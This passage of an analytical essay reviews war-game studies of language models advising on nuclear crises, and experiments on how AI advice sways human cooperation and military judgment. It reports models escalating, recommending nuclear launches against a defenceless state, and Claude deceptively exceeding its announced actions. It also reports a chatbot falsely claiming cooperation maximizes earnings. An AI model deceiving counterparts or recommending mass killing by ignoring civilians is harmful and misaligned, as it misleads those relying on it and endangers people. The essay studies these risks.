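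Language models learn from text by officials, strategists, novelists and people arguing on the internet, so there is no strong reason to expect the models' advice to resemble that of the cautious people who played Schelling's games.

### The first war games between language models

The best-known early test was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. Elbaum and Panter describe its design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). One model played all eight countries in a simulation lasting 14 days. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The simulation started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Rivera's team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each simulation ten times.

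All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Nuclear attacks were rare but sudden, and they followed no predictable pattern. The worst model was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers more like the ones people rated highly. This suggests that such training reduces escalation, though one model without it is weak evidence.

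Elbaum and Panter wanted to know how easily a user could make a model calmer. They repeated the neutral version of the game with Mistral-7B, a small model whose developer had done little to make it avoid harmful answers. They first lowered its "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They then restored the usual setting and tried adding a few words to the instructions. Here are the average escalation scores from ten runs of each version:

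| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Temperature cut by half | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature close to zero | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model first writes about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model first writes about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Giving the model a fifty-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 percent. Without any changes, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per simulation, or 0.64 for all eight countries combined. When the model wrote about de-escalation before acting, no country took a nuclear action in any of the ten runs.

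Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a model's tendency to escalate isn't fixed. But they didn't measure whether the countries achieved anything besides calm, so we can't distinguish good judgment from passivity. A few dozen words can more than halve a model's aggression, which isn't entirely reassuring, since an official who wants a tougher recommendation can presumably get one just as easily.

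### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Payne ran longer games in which models could learn about each other. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One superpower had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who liked risk. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

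In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw the options described in words, but Payne numbered them to measure escalation. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was accidental.

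This is how often each model reached each level:

| Model | Nuclear threats or alerts | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. That figure is probably too high, because he seems to count every action above a certain number on the scale, and some of the higher actions were threats. In one game Claude threatened a strategic attack and described this as "staying below actual nuclear use", but the action would still have counted as passing the tactical level.

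Accidents also raised the figures. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began when the program replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more severe one. The model had chosen a final warning in one case and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. But the accident in the second case enlarged a nuclear war that was already under way. Even a fairly generous correction for accidents would leave far more nuclear use than Schelling saw among officials.

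### What the models said about striking

Some of Payne's scenarios pitted a rising power against a declining one, and in every one of these games the models made the better-now-than-later argument for acting before the balance shifted. Claude, playing the side with "limited time before my position deteriorates further", concluded that it had to seize the opportunity.

But the models got this argument from the scenario, which said that the opportunity might not come again. Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage. The games therefore show that a model will readily adopt the argument when its instructions suggest it. That is still a concern, because real briefings contain similar lines. *NSC 68*, for example, warned of a disastrous situation in 1954. In the passages Payne quotes, the models don't estimate how likely or how bad the later danger would be, and General Anderson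 didn't either.

The models' reasoning also put great weight on not looking weak. Claude justified escalating by writing that if it backed down, every rival would learn that "sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". In Pauly's games, by contrast, concern for reputation was a reason not to use nuclear weapons, because players thought the world would condemn them.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and none of the three models chose any of them in 21 games, even when losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

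Claude was also often deceptive. At low levels of conflict it did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. Like the selfish player in the model by Kreps and his coauthors, Claude built a reputation, in this case for keeping its word. Its opponents never learned that they couldn't rely on that reputation once the conflict became serious.

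### Was there a taboo?

Payne concludes that the models had no taboo against using nuclear weapons. They discussed tactical strikes as a way of applying pressure, and Gemini threatened to launch everything it had at the enemy's "population centers". None expressed horror. They did treat all-out nuclear war as different from more limited strikes, but people have usually set the threshold at the first use of any nuclear weapon.

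GPT-5.2 was a partial exception. It tried to limit its strikes to military targets and avoid cities, and it never deliberately chose all-out war. Payne suspects that reinforcement learning from human feedback trained it to avoid escalation, though he admits that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

His main explanation for the missing taboo is that models don't feel fear. He also mentions that they learn from a large Cold War literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. One commentator in War on the Rocks suggests that nuclear strategists may now have a duty to consider what AI systems will learn from their writing. League and Dawson, who ran their own war game between AI players, think nobody knows yet what causes AI systems to escalate (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, 2026).

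A simpler possibility is that the game rewarded escalation. A model could win by taking territory or knocking out its opponent, and losing was final. Payne had no human players, so we don't know what people would have done under the same rules. Schelling's officials might still have been cautious, but RAND's mathematicians were not cautious when they played a game with similar incentives.

### Deadlines and the prisoner's dilemma

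GPT-5.2 escalated and won more often when it knew the game's deadline. In the nine games without a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. In the 12 games with a deadline, it always reached that level and won three quarters of the time. In one of them, it was mostly restrained for 18 turns and then launched an expanded nuclear campaign on the last turn.

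This looks a lot like the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, such as the one Alchian and Williams played. But GPT-5.2 was about to lose, which could explain its attack just as well. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, and Payne says he can't completely separate the two effects.

Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had tested models on the prisoner's dilemma in 2025. By Payne's account, they ran tournaments in which models from three companies made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which worked very badly against hostile opponents. Anthropic's Claude adjusted more flexibly. In explaining their moves, the models discussed how long the game was likely to last and what strategy the opponent was using, both of which a good adviser in a repeated dilemma would want to know.

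The models don't all play the standard equilibrium. An official who asked three of them about the same rival might be told by one to exploit it, by another to trust it and by the third to wait and see. An older model, GPT-3.5, played more like ordinary people. Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker reported in 2024 that it reproduced human tendencies toward cooperation and fairness in standard games.

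A model's play in the prisoner's dilemma is at best a weak guide to how it would behave in a nuclear crisis. Payne sees striking parallels between the two, but they are easier to see for some models than for others. GPT-5.2 was as trusting as its predecessors, but only when it had no deadline. Gemini was the most ruthless player in the dilemma, yet in the nuclear crises it threatened strategic attacks less than half as often as Claude did.

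### Advising the only nuclear power

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes the simulation closest to the American position before 1949. The paper appeared in August and reports tests from March 1. Nine models advised a fictional state, Alpha, which was competing with another, Beta, for control of a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. Each model made one decision, in the last round, after nine rounds of rising tension that Touchent had written in advance. It could choose any level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 8 meant full-scale conventional war and 10 meant a nuclear launch. A launch would eliminate Beta and win the game at once, and Beta couldn't retaliate.

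The instructions said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing, tied or winning, and whether the instructions were in English, Japanese, French or Portuguese. Each model answered 30 times in each version. These are the percentages of answers that recommended a launch in English and in Japanese:

| Model | Losing: English, Japanese | Tied: English, Japanese | Winning: English, Japanese |
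|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90, 43 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97, 90 | 93, 17 | 40, 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10, 0 | 33, 0 | 7, 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 53, 13 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93, 97 | 88, 97 | 79, 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100, 100 | 100, 93 | 100, 97 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100, 93 | 100, 87 | 100, 97 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100, 93 | 83, 93 | 100, 87 |

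The most disturbing results come from the games that Alpha was already winning. In these games a launch wasn't the only best move, although Touchent describes it as the best move in every version. Alpha controlled 55 percent of the resource and Beta 10 percent. A side could gain only by choosing a higher level than the other, and Beta couldn't go above 8. By choosing 8, Alpha could prevent Beta from gaining anything and be certain to win.

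Launching therefore gained Alpha nothing that its leaders had asked for, and an adviser who cared even slightly about Beta's people should have rejected it. Five of the nine models launched at least 79 percent of the time in English. GPT-5.2 falsely wrote that any other move would leave "residual uncertainty". In one of the runs where it launched, Sonnet wrote that "the marginal cost of launching is zero", which was true of the score only because the score left out Beta's people.

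When Alpha was losing, it could win only by launching, and most models chose to launch. But in Japanese, Opus refused more than half the time. In one answer, it acknowledged that defeat was certain without a launch, called the launch a question of moral principle and accepted defeat.

### Why would Japanese make a difference?

Touchent tested Sonnet further on the version that Alpha was winning, this time also telling it which language to reason in:

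| | Reasons in English | Reasons in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| **English instructions** | 93% | 37% |
| **Japanese instructions** | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning mattered much more than the language of the instructions. Sonnet also launched in 93 percent of these runs in English, compared with 40 percent in the main experiment, although the only change was an added sentence telling it to do its analysis in English. A user might easily add such a sentence without expecting it to affect the advice.

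Sonnet used moral language more often in Japanese than in English, and it seemed less likely to recommend a launch when it used such language. Of its 30 English answers in the main experiment when Alpha was winning, 13 contained moral words, and only one of those recommended a launch, compared with 11 of the other 17. But Touchent chose the list of moral words after looking at the answers, and the words may have accompanied the decision without causing it.

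Touchent suggests that Japanese preserves the memory of the atomic bombings through its many everyday words for people and things that survived them, but the models almost never mentioned that history. The Japanese name for Hiroshima appears once in 8,646 answers. French also reduced Sonnet's launches to zero when Alpha was winning, and the same explanation doesn't apply to French. Other languages were not always safer than English. Gemini Pro launched every time in French. When the sides were tied, Opus never launched in English but launched 30 percent of the time in Portuguese.

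Claude Opus had translated the instructions, so some of the difference may come from the translation. But translation can't explain why there were so few launches when the instructions were in English and the reasoning was in Japanese.

Alpha was in a much better position to attack than America was in the late 1940s. American planners doubted that atomic bombs would win a war, whereas Alpha's adviser could count on one launch to end the conflict. But Alpha had less reason to attack, because Beta could never acquire nuclear weapons and the argument for striking now rather than later didn't apply. The simulation tested whether a model would recommend destroying a defenseless country for a larger share of a resource, and nobody in Truman's government proposed anything like that.

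### Nuclear choices for real countries

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a far larger study, gives a calmer picture. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them crises that could escalate. They varied which real country was making the decision and asked eight models every question five times, which produced 380,560 answers. In a crisis, a model could recommend against escalating, or recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

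Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues consider these results consistent with a taboo against nuclear use, but they worry that advisers who suggest nuclear threats so readily could make them seem normal.

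For an official who wants advice, the most important result may be how often a model gave different answers to the same question. All five answers to a question about a crisis agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers and neither in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42 percent. An official who asked DeepSeek only once could easily receive a nuclear recommendation without learning that asking again might produce a different answer. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

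The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a sample of answers about China, a quarter mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. An earlier benchmark by Jensen and others, which Elbaum and Panter describe, found that models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. That benchmark used older models and measured escalation more broadly, but its different result is a good reason not to treat either pattern as permanent.

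Adding two sentences, one saying that the country's survival was at stake and one raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option, increased nuclear recommendations by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models. This increase is modest compared with the effect of language on Sonnet.

The models also agreed much more on some subjects than on others. They nearly always advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them. But GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate with arms-control agreements about 70 percent of the time. Gemini did so even though it was the model most likely to recommend no escalation in a crisis, so a test that covers only crises would not show how much a model's advice can vary by subject.

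### The same model in three studies

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies. It recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of Jensen's crises, reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 percent of Payne's games and launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs in every version. Similarly, DeepSeek V3.2, which was in two of the studies, hardly ever recommended nuclear use in Jensen's crises but launched at least 83 percent of the time in Touchent's runs. One can't usefully say how willing GPT-5.2 is to recommend a nuclear attack without also saying how the situation was described to it.

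Part of the gap between Jensen and Payne arises because a model has many chances to escalate during a game. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in slightly under half of the games, well short of 95 percent. The rest probably comes from the opponents, who were escalating too, and from the deadlines and the rules for winning.

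Touchent's models were given a goal and a score that ignored the victims, and nothing after the game counted, while Jensen's were given a crisis involving a real country and no score. This is RAND's old specification problem, in which somebody first has to define "best". Human players in the 1950s and 1960s considered many things that weren't in the rules, such as what the allies would think or whether the Soviets were as frightened as they were. Some models also did this in some languages, while others only maximized the score.

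None of these three studies included human players, so they don't show how experts would have answered the same questions. The best-known direct comparison is from 2024, when Max Lamparth and colleagues put language models and national security experts through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices varied greatly with the scenario. Payne adds that the models couldn't represent meaningful differences between the opponents they faced. But the crisis offered no nuclear options, and the models are now old.

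Jensen and colleagues want experts to answer their scenarios next. Anyone who runs that study should also test newer models, because developers have replaced most of the models used in the 2026 studies. Touchent warns that a company can change a model without changing its name, so even repeating the same test might produce different figures today. A government would also add its own instructions, documents and software, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system that officials will use.

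## How people respond to advice from experts and from AI

A language model that recommends a nuclear attack is dangerous only if the recommendation changes what someone does. In most experiments on this question, people play small games for small sums of money, and a few minutes with a chatbot are often enough to change how they play. Chatbots that argue for selfishness seem to have more effect than those that argue for cooperation. The few studies of security decisions have somewhat more encouraging results, at least for young officers.

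### A few minutes with a chatbot

In *AI Advice and Cooperation*, Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024) gave 400 Americans four minutes with ChatGPT before they played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. Each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 1. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote cooperation to some players and defection to others. Only some players knew which choice their own and the other player's chatbot promoted.

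Players who didn't know the chatbot was biased defected more often when it promoted defecting. When it promoted cooperating, it had no clear effect on their choices but made them more optimistic that the other player would cooperate. The researchers expected players who knew about the bias to ignore the advice, but it changed their choices and beliefs too.

One player asked the cooperative chatbot for the best strategy to win. It recommended cooperating and claimed that this would maximize the player's earnings, which is false in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A chatbot promoting defection can argue for it truthfully. The experiment is therefore less reassuring about honest advisers than about advisers willing to mislead their clients for the common good.

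*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with 1,283 people, mostly in groups of five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and chose how many to contribute to preventing a flood. If a group of five contributed at least 30 tokens in total, everyone kept the rest of their tokens. If it fell short, there was an 80 percent chance that everyone lost them. Some players made a first choice, talked to an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds and then made a final choice. The researchers tailored some of the assistants' arguments to how much each player cared about other people's earnings.

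| Advice | Rounds in which the group succeeded, out of 5 | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message urging high contributions | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, tailored | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, tailored | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The cooperative assistants' effect faded after the first round, while the selfish assistants' effect lasted the whole game. Møller and colleagues worry that selfishness may be easier to entrench than cooperation. They could be right, but the comparison wasn't quite even. The selfish assistants typically asked players to cut their contributions by two or three tokens, while the cooperative ones asked for only one more. Groups without advice already succeeded in three quarters of the rounds, so the success rate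 had more room to fall than to rise. Some of the lasting damage may also have come from players losing trust in each other after a failed round, rather than from the later conversations.

The selfish advice was often bad even for a selfish person. If the other four players contribute 6 tokens each, a fifth who also contributes 6 keeps 4 for certain. A fifth who contributes 5 has only a 20 percent chance of keeping the other 5, which averages 1 token. People who talked to the selfish assistants earned less than people who got no advice. A competent adviser working only for its client would have recommended contributing just enough to reach the target. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily AI can talk people out of cooperating than of what honest advice would do.

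### What advisers recommend when nobody tells them which side to take

In both experiments, researchers decided what the AI would promote. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, also asked two chatbots for advice without telling them what to promote. The game was a one-shot public goods game, which is like a prisoner's dilemma with more players. Each of four people has 20 tokens, and every token contributed pays 0.4 to each member of the group. Each player ends up with 32 if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back only 0.4, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

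ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing in 95 of 100 runs, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing in 43 and everything in 54. Their advice also differed in a "weakest-link" game, in which everybody does best if all four players make the maximum effort, but effort is wasted if even one holds back. Gemini recommended maximum effort in 95 of 100 runs, and ChatGPT recommended no effort in 81. ChatGPT's advice is harder to defend in this game, because even selfish players can profit from making the maximum effort if they trust each other to do the same. In this respect the game resembles Schelling's model of surprise attack.

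Older models may have been more cooperative. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) tested a language model as an adviser, and the model's first recommendation was cooperative in 29 of 36 cases. In another four, the model refused to choose and said it was important for the client to decide.

Advice can also raise cooperation when nobody is trying to manipulate the player. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026) compared advice from people and from generative AI in three games and found that both kinds made players more generous or cooperative. Human advice had the larger effect. It raised contributions in a public goods game by 19 percent. In the stag hunt, which like the weakest-link game rewards people who trust each other, it raised the chance of choosing the option that is best for everyone by 14 percent. Players preferred human advice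 and would pay more for it. Human advisers talked more about norms, while the AI explained the reasoning and discussed risk and strategy.

An organizer can also make human advice more cooperative by choosing which advice people see. *Breeding Cooperation* (2010) reports an experiment in which researchers selected cooperative messages from earlier players and showed them to new ones. This increased cooperation at least as much as letting players talk to each other during the game. A company that trains a language model makes a similar selection when it decides which kinds of answer to reward, but its choice affects far more people.

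### When other people might be taking advice

Atella-Suri and Kube's main experiment compared two sets of people who got no advice. They told 81 participants that nobody in their group could use AI, and another 80 that they couldn't use it themselves but other members of their group might. The first set contributed an average of 9.53 tokens to the public good and the second 7.39, which is 22 percent less. The difference is only just statistically significant by the usual test, so the experiment needs repeating.

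Effort also fell in the weakest-link game, from 12.6 hours to 10.4. The researchers had expected the possibility of AI advice to help there, because a clever adviser should see that maximum effort is best for everyone. Participants felt less close to people who might be using AI. They also had good reason to be unsure what other people's chatbots were recommending, since the two chatbots gave such different advice.

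The theory of repeated games implies that perfect advice can destroy cooperation when everyone knows that everyone has it. In this experiment, even a suspicion that some people might be getting ordinary advice reduced cooperation, but didn't eliminate it. Nearly everyone who would otherwise match other people's contributions was still willing to do so, though less fully. The game lasted only one round, so nobody could find out that their suspicions were wrong.

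Other results are mixed. According to Atella-Suri and Kube, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave some players a chatbot in a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma and found no significant change in overall cooperation, though players without a chatbot thought those who had one were more competitive and less warm. Dvorak and colleagues (2025) let AI make one side's decisions. Trust and cooperation fell when people knew this, but not when they were unsure whether they faced a person or an AI. Jiang and Ye (2026) plan a more direct test in *AI Assistance, Social Preferences, and Beliefs in Economic Games*, with the same people making their decisions first without an AI assistant and then with one. The study's registered end date is December 31.

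### Does studying economics make people defect?

Long before chatbots, economists argued about whether teaching economics amounts to advising people to be selfish. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) collected studies, including several of their own, in which economists behaved more selfishly than other people. In one of them, economics majors were significantly more likely than other students to defect in a prisoner's dilemma (Etzioni, 2015).

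But students choose their subject, and those who find the self-interest model convincing may be more selfish to begin with, as Frank and his coauthors acknowledged. In 1991, John Carter and Michael Irons tried to separate this explanation from the effect of studying economics. They used the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Economics students offered less than other students, but they did so from the start of their studies. Carter and Irons concluded that "economists are born, not made" (quoted in Stand-Up Economist's *Are economists selfish?*).

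Yezer (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, accepted that studying economics might change how students play games and answer surveys, but not that it changed how they behave elsewhere. This objection is reasonable, since students who have just learned that defecting is the "right" answer may treat the game as an exam question. In reply, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996), in *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*, conceded that field experiments and classroom surveys gave ambiguous results. They relied instead on three linked claims: economics teaches that people mostly act out of self-interest, people who believe this expect others to defect, and people who expect defection overwhelmingly defect themselves. They thought this put the burden of proof on anyone who denied that economics training reduces cooperation.

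Frey and Meier (2003) thought Frank and his coauthors had convinced most academics, even though the literature was much less uniform than they suggested. Only two of the earlier studies went beyond the laboratory. In one, researchers left "lost letters" for people to find and counted how many came back. Yezer and his coauthors had even claimed that economists were substantially more cooperative than people in other subjects.

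Economics students probably play more selfishly in experiments, but it is still unclear how much of this their training causes. The experiment on AI use also gives the chain of claims only partial support. The possibility of AI advice barely changed how much people expected others to give, though it had a clearer effect on how much they thought others considered it appropriate to give. The experiments on AI advice have a large advantage over the studies of economists because the researchers assigned the advice at random. The selection problem will return when officials choose whether to consult AI, because those who like formal reasoning may consult it more.

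### Officers and algorithms

A player who follows a chatbot's wrong advice in a game loses a few cents, but people who use AI to choose military targets can kill the wrong people. This can happen through automation bias (relying on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies) or algorithm aversion (rejecting its output even when it is better than human judgment).

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how about 9,000 members of the public in nine countries responded to advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People first identified a target by themselves, then received the advice and could change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, and leveled off among those who knew the most. Responses also depended on how difficult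 the task was and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but say they can't prove it.

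Timing may also explain the difference, because the public had answered by 2023 and the cadets had about two more years to get used to AI and its mistakes. The cadets were also volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and they were not in combat. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". We can't infer much about presidents from any of this, since they are older than cadets and may never have trained with AI.

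The experiment closest to a nuclear decision is in an undergraduate thesis, summarized in *AI-nuclear integration*. It put people in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. In the experiment, an AI system warned of a likely attack. The thesis reports evidence of automation bias in both people and language models. But a survey can't reproduce the fear of a real alert, which could make people more obedient to a machine or more suspicious of it.

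### Influence without obedience

People who see a recommendation and reject it may still have been influenced by it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked people to check facts with help from AI predictions. People gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. But they also put less effort into checking when the AI was confident.

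In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described an experiment in which an AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists who used it. The radiologists moved their assessments toward the AI's, but not far enough, and on average they became no more accurate. Access to the AI helped them when its predictions were confident, but made them less accurate when its predictions were uncertain.

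In Aharon and colleagues' study, the cooperative chatbot changed what uninformed players expected of a stranger but did not clearly change how those players acted. In a crisis, a leader might reject an AI system's recommendation to attack but still come away more convinced that the enemy is about to strike, and that belief could determine what happens the next day. Counting how often leaders overrule their advisers would miss this change in belief.

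### Could honest advice remove restraint?

Suppose two governments really are in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither has attacked, because both leaders feel uneasy about it and haven't worked out what they would gain. Each then gets an honest AI adviser that serves only its own country's material interests. Both advisers explain that attacking is better whatever the other side does, and each leader knows that the other is hearing the same thing. The advice is accurate, but it removes the hesitation that had been protecting both countries.

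Atella-Suri and Kube's first hypothesis is close to this argument. They expected people to associate AI advice with strategic self-interest, so that its availability would reduce cooperation even among people who didn't use it. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, argue more broadly that machine intelligence could unintentionally suppress social norms that help a group. Neither paper is about war, but the link to war comes from Field's account of the Cold War, in which he thinks inhibitions, not calculation, kept the superpowers from striking first.

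Shirado (2025), in *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism*, had 120 pairs of people drive robot cars or virtual cars toward each other in a game of chicken. Greater realism improved the players' results by encouraging them to treat each other reciprocally. Automatic steering also improved their results, but they became more self-centered. So people can lose a useful norm and still do well if a machine prevents the collisions that the norm would have helped them avoid. An adviser that only recommends attacks or concessions gives two countries no comparable protection.

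One reply is that a good adviser would recommend an agreement instead of an attack. This reply is strong when both sides prefer peace but don't trust each other. Babin and Chauhan found that advice helps people in such games, and two advisers could propose inspections that neither leader had thought of. The reply is weaker against Fearon's commitment problem, because both advisers will see that the rising country's promises are worthless. Advisers can also make coordination harder if they disagree, as ChatGPT and Gemini did about the weakest-link game.

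An adviser could also take its client's moral values into account. If a president would be horrified to start a nuclear war, the payoffs aren't those of a prisoner's dilemma, and an honest adviser should recommend waiting. In principle this answers the argument completely, because the adviser that removed restraint was ignoring something its client cared about. In practice somebody has to tell the adviser what those values are and how much they matter, and Touchent's simulation shows how easily instructions can leave them out. Nitze's team called its moral objections imponderable and treated them as decisive. An adviser that asked how many American lives those objections were worth would be treating a prohibition as one factor among others, which a large enough threat could outweigh. It is also unclear whose values would count, a question Helmer had already raised.

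The most promising reply, at least for preventive war, is that an honest adviser can correct false beliefs. Many of the advocates thought war with the Soviet Union was nearly certain, and a good forecaster would have told them it wasn't. But a false belief can also restrain a president. If he refuses to attack because he wrongly thinks the bombers would fail, accurate advice removes his reason for refusing. In 1950 the pessimists about bombing were probably right, so better information would mostly have helped the case for peace, but we can't count on that in the next crisis.

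The argument is therefore sound in a narrow case, where the situation is a real one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the clients' restraint doesn't reflect anything they would want the adviser to count, and the advisers consider only material gains. Most nuclear rivalries probably don't meet the first condition. The third worries me more in practice than in theory, because governments may instruct advisers to consider only material gains.

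### AI advisers and the strategists of the 1950s

RAND had few strategists, and they mostly advised one military service in one country. A single AI model can advise a president, a junior officer and the enemy at the same time. In the 1950s, a strategist also needed a security clearance and an introduction to advise senior officials. Von Neumann could reach the secretary of defense, but most people with opinions about preventive war could not, and Anderson lost his post after sharing his views with a newspaper. An official can now privately ask an AI model for the case for war as often as he likes, with no colleague there to object.

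The strategists worked slowly, which left time for other people to disagree. The Bikini board spent more than a year on its report, and Nitze's team took about two months over *NSC 68*. According to Kahn and colleagues, one American unit with an AI targeting system called Maven needed only twenty people to match the performance of a cell that had used more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes, a process that had once taken hours or days. Targeting is a much narrower task than deciding whether to start a war, but commanders who get used to deciding in minutes may come to think a two-month review takes too long.

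It is harder to judge whether AI advisers would give more uniform advice than human experts. RAND employed both Williams and Brodie, who disagreed about preventive war, and Army and Navy officers had their own reasons to criticize the Air Force's plans. Today's models disagree with one another at least as much, and Jensen and colleagues found that the same model often gives contradictory answers. But if a government buys one system for every office, the Army and the Air Force may make the same mistake, and the president may take their agreement for independent confirmation.

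### A human in the decision

In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reportedly agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the agreement in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions", a much smaller category. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

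Such a rule would help against a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it does little about advice, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still a human involved in the decision. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) let 243 people use an AI adviser, a coach and a delegate in different bargaining games. In their terms, the understanding restricts delegates but not advisers.

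Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI is people's overreliance on it rather than the technology itself. Training reduces overreliance but doesn't eliminate it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that even knowledgeable users can make obvious errors. It draws its cases from Tesla's Autopilot, airliners, and Army and Navy air defense.

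Overriding a machine can also be a mistake. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

More accurate AI may weaken the human check, because people stop checking an adviser that is nearly always right and are then least prepared when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. The West Point cadets had some protection because they had to identify the target themselves before they saw any advice. A commander who sees the recommendation first has no answer of his own to compare it with.
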